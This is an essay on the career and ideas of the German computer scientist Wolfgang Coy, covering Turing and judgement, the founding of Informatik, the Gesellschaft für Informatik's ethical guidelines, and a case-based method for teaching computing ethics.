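While he was dean, Coy wrote an essay on computing, thinking and lifelong education for a volume marking Kreowski's sixtieth birthday. It is his most direct discussion of Turing as a thinker. Coy attributes to Turing the beliefs that all thinking is formal reasoning with symbols and that a finite set of rules can capture it because the brain is finite. He admits that Turing is vague about this, and relies partly on the physicist Roger Penrose for his interpretation.

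Coy doubts that this covers what thinking is for. He draws on Immanuel Kant, for whom thinking also involves judgement, the ability to weigh a situation and then act. A computer may help answer Kant's question "What can I know?", and so make "What should I do?" easier to answer. But a patient who knows the risks of an operation still has to decide whether to have it.

Coy takes the last step of his argument from Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics. Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which makes the problem "undecidable". Von Foerster applied that word to questions such as whom to marry or whether to emigrate. Since no rule dictates the answer, people are free to choose and therefore responsible for the choice. Coy concludes that even if someone had computed everything computable, the ethical questions would remain, and that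 education should develop the judgement they require.

The argument depends on two meanings of "undecidable". Turing's theorem is about a precisely defined question with a correct answer for each program. The question of whether to emigrate may have no correct answer, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Coy notices the shift and calls it von Foerster's twist, but he still presents the ethical conclusion as if it dissolved Turing's thesis. The point about responsibility is sound without the logic, but it doesn't dissolve the thesis, because someone could hold both that the brain works like a Turing machine and that people are responsible for their decisions.

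Coy is also too dismissive of AI here. He complains that its favourite topics had changed from chess to language to robots to swarms without bringing anyone much closer to answering whether a machine can think. But Turing had set that question aside as too meaningless to discuss, and asked what machines could do. Coy quotes Turing's hope that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields" as an example of Turing's lack of caution, but they now do so in mathematics and programming.

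### Why Informatik won and cybernetics lost

Von Foerster's field, cybernetics, had once looked like the science of the future. Norbert Wiener presented it in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, as in a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. In *The Contest of Faculties* (2004), Coy asks why West German universities created separate departments for Informatik but not for cybernetics.

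Coy argues that cybernetics was too broad as a science and too narrow as a method. It was supposed to explain everything from radio receivers to ethnography, and universities had no place for anything so vague. Its practical method was the feedback loop, which is limited compared with software that can do almost anything. Meanwhile, employers needed people who understood computers. In 1969 the federal government began funding eighteen university groups in Informatik, and after that nobody saw a need for a second, closely related discipline.

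Some East German faculties did take the name "cybernetics". A Soviet article of 1952 had attacked the field as obscurantist, but official opinion changed after Stalin, and Georg Klaus, a philosopher at Humboldt-Universität, defended it in a series of books. Coy's explanation of why cybernetics never became a faculty therefore applies to the West, although even there the Technical University of Berlin first called its computer science department "Kybernetik".

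In the second half of his account, Coy describes what Informatik left out. The French Academy had defined *informatique* in 1967 as a science that serves human knowledge and communication in technical, economic and social life. The Germans borrowed the French word but gave it the narrower content of American computer science. The founders defined the subject mainly by what it excluded. They largely ignored employers, who wanted graduates who could handle business data processing, as well as psychology, economics and the study of organisations.

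They excluded so much that little was left to teach. In the curriculum plan that nearly all departments adopted, Informatik itself took up only 18 of 80 weekly hours in the first two years and 24 of 72 in the next two. Coy thinks more tolerant mathematicians or engineers could have absorbed it as a specialisation. The recorded hours support his view that the subject's boundaries were partly a political choice, though this history also suits his aim of putting the social questions back in.

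### The case for a separate subject

In a text on an Informatik that is "neither complete nor free of contradiction", published in 2001 and again in a 2002 volume, Coy considers whether every lecturer could simply cover the social side of their own topic. He agrees that all applied courses should discuss the setting in which people use software. A programming lecturer can easily explain, for instance, that banks have their own rounding rules, so their programmers often calculate in decimal because ordinary binary arithmetic cannot represent a sum like 0.10 exactly.

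But Coy argues that information law, the economics of software and professional ethics are too large to cover properly in passing. Universities divide the rest of Informatik into separate subjects because it is complex, and the same reason applies here. A separate subject can also look at the discipline as a whole, which no specialist course does. He therefore demanded an independent I&G unit in every Informatik department.

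The teaching has to be different too, since students of Informatik are used to problems with one best solution. Coy borrowed a method from law schools, in which students take opposing sides of a current controversy in a kind of public hearing. He also recommended telling a lecture as a story, which he said had worked well in Berlin.

His argument about expertise is convincing, but a separate chair is also easy to abolish. By 2012, Bremen and Berlin's two other large universities had given up theirs.

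### The succession

On Coy's 65th birthday, 3 November 2012, six younger colleagues and former students published *Per Anhalter durch die Turing-Galaxis* ("The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Turing Galaxy"), which includes Booss-Bavnbek's memoir. Its editorial is a comic sketch in which six exhausted editors agree to avoid a personality cult and not to mention that the book is a Festschrift. One chapter is called "stuck-at", after the faults in Coy's early circuits.

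One of the editors, Rainer Rehak, was worried about the chair. The university was advertising it as "Informatics and Society and the Didactics of Informatics", and Rehak (2012), in *Was war denn nochmal IuG?* ("What Was I&G Again?"), described what he had seen of the search. Candidates gave public talks in two rounds. The committee invited three of them back, so Rehak presumed they were its favourites:

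| Candidate | Field, according to Rehak | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alke Martens | Teaching of informatics, e-learning, learning through games | No background in I&G |
| Niels Pinkwart | Intelligent tutoring systems, including for legal argument | Not I&G, and only distantly related to didactics |
| Jochen Koubek | Information society, digital media, law, and didactics | Strong in both fields |

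Rehak made clear that this was his personal view. He doesn't mention that Koubek had worked in Coy's group, where Rehak was later a student assistant. Rehak was therefore recommending someone from the same school, though that doesn't make Koubek a worse candidate.

FIfF appealed to Berlin's senator for education and research, Sandra Scheeres, who would make the final decision. In a statement dated 22 December 2012, FIfF (2013) warned of an appointment with little or no connection to I&G. It feared that people would mistake the field for a loose collection of topics such as interface design and data protection. FIfF argued that the field's real task was to enable everyone affected by a technology to judge it for themselves.

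In the statement, FIfF named no candidates but attacked intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt exercises and hints to each learner. It insisted that education needs individual human attention and said that, after four decades of research, programming "understanding" into a computer was a far-fetched wish.

Pinkwart got the job in 2013. There was a good case for appointing him, because half of the post was about teaching. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Vice President for Academic Affairs*, he had studied computer science and mathematics in a teacher-education programme, written his doctorate on systems for collaborative modelling in education, and worked at Carnegie Mellon University before becoming a professor in Clausthal. Rehak's remark that he was only distantly connected with didactics seems unfair. Coy's own group had also put a lot of work into teaching with computers.

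The complaint about I&G has more merit. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Nils Pinkwart* lists digital education, learning analytics and inclusion in e-learning among Pinkwart's research fields. These are social questions, but they are much narrower than Coy's mixture of history, law, media and philosophy. Pinkwart became the university's vice-president for academic affairs in October 2021, and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Team* lists Gergana Vladova as the professor standing in for him. The chair's name still includes "Informatik und Gesellschaft", now after didactics.

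## Professional ethics in the GI and FIfF, and the years after retirement

Alongside his university posts, Coy spent three decades trying to make ethics a normal topic in the German computing profession, mostly within the GI. By his account, the GI had earlier been so unwilling to discuss ethics that some of its members started their own organisation.

### The founding of FIfF

In the early 1980s, West Germans debated NATO's plan to station new nuclear missiles in their country. In his 2018 speech on teaching ethics, Coy says that during this debate the GI's executive committee declared the ethical questions of Informatik outside its remit, and that computer scientists founded FIfF in response. He adds that nobody can now establish whether the committee spoke for the members.

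Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, gives a different reason and doesn't mention a refusal by the GI. The founders, who met in Bonn on 2 June 1984, feared that computing and the arms industry were becoming increasingly entangled. The year before, computer scientists had warned against "programmed nuclear war", and a peace group had formed in Coy's own department in Bremen. FIfF's model was an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which sent Joseph Weizenbaum and Alan Borning to the founding meeting.

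The two accounts are compatible, since people may have organised because of the missiles, and outside the GI because its leaders wouldn't discuss them. But the claim about the GI depends on what Coy remembered 34 years later, in front of a FIfF audience. Streibl didn't join until 1988, so he wasn't describing the founding from experience. Coy says nearly all FIfF members also belonged to the GI and stayed in it, so the break can't have been very deep.

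Neither account names Coy as a founder. His web page of December 2012 lists him as an "expert" in the GI's section on I&G and as the German delegate to the committee on "ICT and Society" of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. According to Streibl, he addressed FIfF's annual conference in 1994 as *Sprecher* (spokesman) of the GI section and encouraged FIfF to keep acting as a political watchdog. He returned in September 2001 for a discussion on computing and war, which Radio Bremen broadcast live less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. *An den Enden der Informatik* (2017), a summary of one of his talks in FIfF-Kommunikation, names him as a member of FIfF's advisory board.

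### The Ethical Guidelines

The GI changed its mind fairly quickly. In 1987, its executive committee approved a group on "Informatik and responsibility" at the request of some members. The following year, Coy, Feuerstein and 12 colleagues (1988) presented a twelve-page paper, *Informatik und Verantwortung*, at the GI's annual conference. The GI's journal *Informatik Spektrum* published a text with the same title in 1989 and a set of Ethical Guidelines in 1993.

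The GI adopted the Guidelines in 1994 and revised them in 2004 and 2018. In its fiftieth-anniversary brochure, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2019) says Coy was involved in all three versions.

The GI also asked its members whether they approved of the first version. Coy wrote in 2001 that a very large majority did. In 2018 he recalled perhaps 20 votes against and hundreds in favour. This was a small turnout for a society that had about 20,000 individual members by 2019, even if it was smaller in 1994. Few members objected strongly enough to vote against the first version, but the result is not evidence that most members cared about it.

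In an interview for the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), Coy describes the changes between versions only in general terms. He says that the first version concentrated on people's situation at work, with a strong emphasis on research and teaching. The scope then widened as computers spread into almost every part of society. By 2018 the GI was offering guidance to everyone who designs, makes, operates or uses IT systems, including non-members. The preamble to the GI's *Unsere Ethischen Leitlinien* (2018) also refers to the values behind the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The reference to the Charter must have been added after 1994, because the EU proclaimed the Charter only in 2000.

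An online discussion of the draft 2018 revision produced about 150 comments, which the ethics group worked into the text. The executive committee then spent a whole evening on it, guided by the GI's president and Stefan Ullrich, one of the editors of Coy's Festschrift. The president of the Swiss computing society had taken part in the group, and Don Gotterbarn of the American ACM had asked in detail what the Germans were doing. Coy was very satisfied with the result but admitted that he was "somewhat exhausted" by ethics. The printed Guidelines are dated 29 June 2018, but Coy said on 29 September that the committee had given its final approval "this week", so either a formal step remained after June or he misremembered.

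### Rules without a penalty

In the Guidelines, the GI and its members commit themselves to comply (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2018), but the GI has no effective way of making them do so. Coy compares it with the ACM, whose members accept an obligation to follow its code when they join, and the British Computer Society, which works a little like a trade union and can expel people. Those expelled used to be barred from certain jobs, for example in the public sector, though Coy wasn't sure whether this was still true. He says the GI can't do such things. In Germany, people can work as programmers without belonging to the GI, so expulsion would be a mild punishment.

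This is a serious weakness if the Guidelines are meant to restrain people determined to behave badly. Hannes Federrath, the GI's president at the time, warned in the anniversary brochure that they must not become a fig leaf. Coy says the ethics group never meant them as Ten Commandments. The aim stated in the preamble is to make moral conflicts at work a matter for shared thought and action. Such rules do little about a colleague who never reads them, but they can help an employee who wants to raise an objection and needs something to point to.

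A few years after the Second World War, the Association of German Engineers (VDI) drew up a declaration for its profession, which Coy took as an example of what to avoid. He respected the attempt to face what engineers had helped to do, but made fun of the language. The declaration said that the engineer was to place the honour of his profession above purely economic advantage, which Coy remarked was not quite the start-up mentality. Few engineers would disagree with such a sentence, but it gives them no practical guidance for their daily work.

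### Learning to talk about a conflict

The GI's specialist group on informatics and ethics therefore began to collect cases. In 2009 Coy and four colleagues, led by Debora Weber-Wulff, published *Gewissensbisse* ("Pangs of Conscience"), a book of ethical problems in computing. A regular column in *Informatik Spektrum*, *Gewissensbits*, continued the idea. Each case describes a conflict in about one page and leaves the solution open.

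Coy describes the method as outlining the problem, presenting an open case, discussing it and summing up, after which people can act. Three or four people discuss in a group whether anything needs to be done, and what. They must argue logically, accept that there are facts, and answer truthfully if someone asks whose interests they represent. Coy takes this last condition from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The group should look for a consensus that allows its members to act together.

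The following case is invented, but it has the same form:

*Jana works for a small software company. Her program ranks applicants for a city's subsidised flats, and the city has asked her to deduct a point for every change of address in the past five years, because frequent moves may indicate an unreliable tenant. While testing it, she notices that families from the city's emergency shelters end up near the bottom. The city itself moves them from one shelter to the next. Her manager says that the customer has approved the rule. The program goes live on Monday. What should Jana do?*

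The first person in the group thinks it is clear that Jana must remove the rule. A second objects that she would be secretly changing a program that a public authority ordered, and that the next programmer might use the same freedom to add a worse rule. A third asks how housing officers use the ranking. If they read every application, a low place may mean a delay of a few days, but if they only look at the first fifty, these families will never get a flat. Nobody in the group knows which is true, and the first speaker had not thought to ask.

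The fourth person defends the city, since empty flats and unpaid rent cost it money that could go to other tenants. When someone asks whether he has a personal interest, he says that his sister works in the housing department. His argument may still be right, but the others now know why he came to it so easily.

They agree that the city probably wanted to measure reliability but has measured its own shelter policy instead. They also agree that Jana should first show the housing department, before Monday, what the rule does to real applications and propose that moves between shelters don't count. If her manager forbids this, she should put her objection in writing. They still disagree about whether she should go to the press if the city refuses. The discussion has turned "remove the rule" into a question for a particular office and a proposal that the office could accept.

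Coy found that real discussions often begin with everyone saying that the matter is clear. Then one person explains what is clear, and another says that it isn't like that at all. He once spent three quarters of an hour with the president of the GI just working out what one such "clear" case was about. They didn't find a solution, but they had understood something by the end.

The method has spread beyond the GI's own meetings. In Kleinen's *Exercise 01*, for a course at Berlin's HTW university of applied sciences, groups of three or four students choose a scenario, discuss it and present it to the class. Each student then writes a separate reflection on how the Guidelines apply. The written reflection is a sensible addition, because a quiet student can otherwise get through a group discussion without forming an opinion.

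### Why Coy distrusted thinking alone

Coy thought that discussion would produce better systems as well as better morals. He argued that a design can go wrong because the designers misunderstand what the customer wants, or because what the customer wants makes no sense. In both cases, people should have talked to each other first. A designer needs to know where people will use the system, what they will use it for, and what could go wrong. Coy no longer believed that anyone could find this out without discussion, and he considered the "monological" thinking he criticised in ethics a major cause of design errors too.

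The circuits in Coy's early work are different, because an engineer who knows the correct output can test them without consulting anyone. Jana's program would pass such a test because it deducts exactly the points the city asked for. Only someone who knows about the shelters can see the mistake.

Coy offers no data on how many errors arise this way, and some design errors are ordinary miscalculations that a careful person could find alone. Groups also make mistakes together. Four computer scientists may all forget the shelters, and their agreement would then make them more confident. Who takes part matters too, and a classroom exercise usually lacks the people with the most at stake, here the families.

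In the same speech, Coy dismissed a technical aid to discussion he had just come across, a system that used a search engine to find arguments on controversial topics and assembled them into opposing positions. He called the idea sick, apologised to any colleagues who might be in the room, and predicted that it would not work.

This was wrong as a technical prediction. Language models now set out the arguments on both sides of almost any controversy within seconds, and they can also help a group agree. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft joint statements for small groups in Britain that disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups ended up less divided. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine, after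 the philosopher on whom Coy relied.

A designer working alone can now also ask a model what she has overlooked, and its answer may well include the shelters. This weakens Coy's claim that such insights require a discussion. His case for teaching students to argue is stronger. Someone still has to persuade the housing department, and a student who reads a finished list of objections gets no practice in listening to an opponent or admitting a personal interest.

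### The "ends" of Informatik

Coy retired in 2013 but kept working at Humboldt-Universität. He had been on the board of its research cluster "Bild Wissen Gestaltung" ("Image Knowledge Gestaltung") in 2012, and FIfF's journal described him in 2017 and 2018 as still working in this interdisciplinary laboratory. His profile there lists knowledge systems and intellectual property among his research fields, continuing the interests of his Berlin chair.

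At FIfF's 2016 conference, Coy gave a talk on the "ends" of Informatik, which FIfF-Kommunikation summarised. Physics began with objects of ordinary size and later extended to particles and the cosmos. Coy thought that Informatik was extending similarly towards tiny networked devices and enormous data centres. People overlook both until something goes wrong. The data centres are windowless buildings, often without a sign, and the word "cloud" makes them harder to picture. The small devices are in plain sight, but their owners forget what they can do. Secret services once had to break into a flat to install a microphone, but Coy pointed out that people now buy a loudspeaker with several microphones and put it in the living room themselves.

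He was less convincing on data analysis. He distinguished algorithms, which compute a definite result in a finite number of steps, from heuristics, which give only vague predictions. His example was the weather forecast, which keeps changing despite ever more sensors and computers. He saw no reason why large amounts of data should make customers easier to predict than the weather, and he thought it greatly exaggerated to say that neural networks could make reliable predictions and do away with theories.

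But a forecasting program is an algorithm by Coy's own definition. It computes a definite result, which may be wrong because the measurements are incomplete and the atmosphere magnifies small errors. The weather has also proved a bad example for his purpose. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network alongside its physical model, and the network does better on many measures. Coy was right that theory would remain useful, since such networks learn from records of past weather that physical models helped to produce.

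He was most indignant about "algorithmic ethics", the idea that engineers could program a self-driving car to make moral decisions in an accident. He asked what would happen if two cars from different manufacturers met on the road, each programmed with a different ethics. For example, one might brake hard to protect a pedestrian, while the car behind it swerves onto the pavement to protect its own passengers. Common rules could prevent some of these conflicts, just as traffic law makes everyone drive on the same side. But people would first have to agree on the rules, and no car can compute whose safety should count for more. Coy's objection fits his method, in which people have to settle such questions by talking to one another.

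### The Weizenbaum Medal and the latest record

FIfF awarded Coy its Weizenbaum Medal in Berlin on 29 September 2018. The medal commemorates Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and became a prominent critic of his field. FIfF honoured Coy for his "extraordinary services" to I&G in teaching and research. It also cited his idea of the Turing galaxy in its press release, *HU-Professor Wolfgang Coy mit Weizenbaum-Medaille ausgezeichnet* (2018), published on the website of Adlershof, Berlin's science district.

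In his speech for FIfF, Kreowski particularly praised Coy's breadth. He said most other specialists in I&G confined themselves to one aspect, such as data protection, ergonomics or changes in working life, while Coy combined the whole field with media theory and cultural history. This is a fair description of Coy's publications, and such breadth may help explain why it was so hard to find a similar successor for his chair. Kreowski listed *Gewissensbisse* among Coy's books but didn't mention the Ethical Guidelines, which Coy then discussed for much of his own speech.

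Coy published little after that. *Informatik und Gesellschaft* (2018), in FIfF-Kommunikation, contains his obituary of Jürgen Friedrich, the last holder of Bremen's I&G chair. In 2019 he wrote in *Informatik Spektrum* about the Guidelines' "long way" to a third version. His latest paper in the database listing is "13 Jahre Gewissensbits: Wir ziehen um!" ("13 Years of Gewissensbits: We're Moving!"), from 2022. By then younger colleagues, among them his former student assistant, were also writing for the *Gewissensbits* column. Rehak, Becker and Junginger (2022), for example, asked its readers how they would judge a case.

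The 2022 article is Coy's latest documented activity. FIfF's journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, last listed him on the advisory board in 2018, and his undated laboratory profile lists him as professor emeritus. He is not among the contributors to the journal's March 2026 issue, *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft*, or its June 2026 issue, *Digitale Souveränität*.
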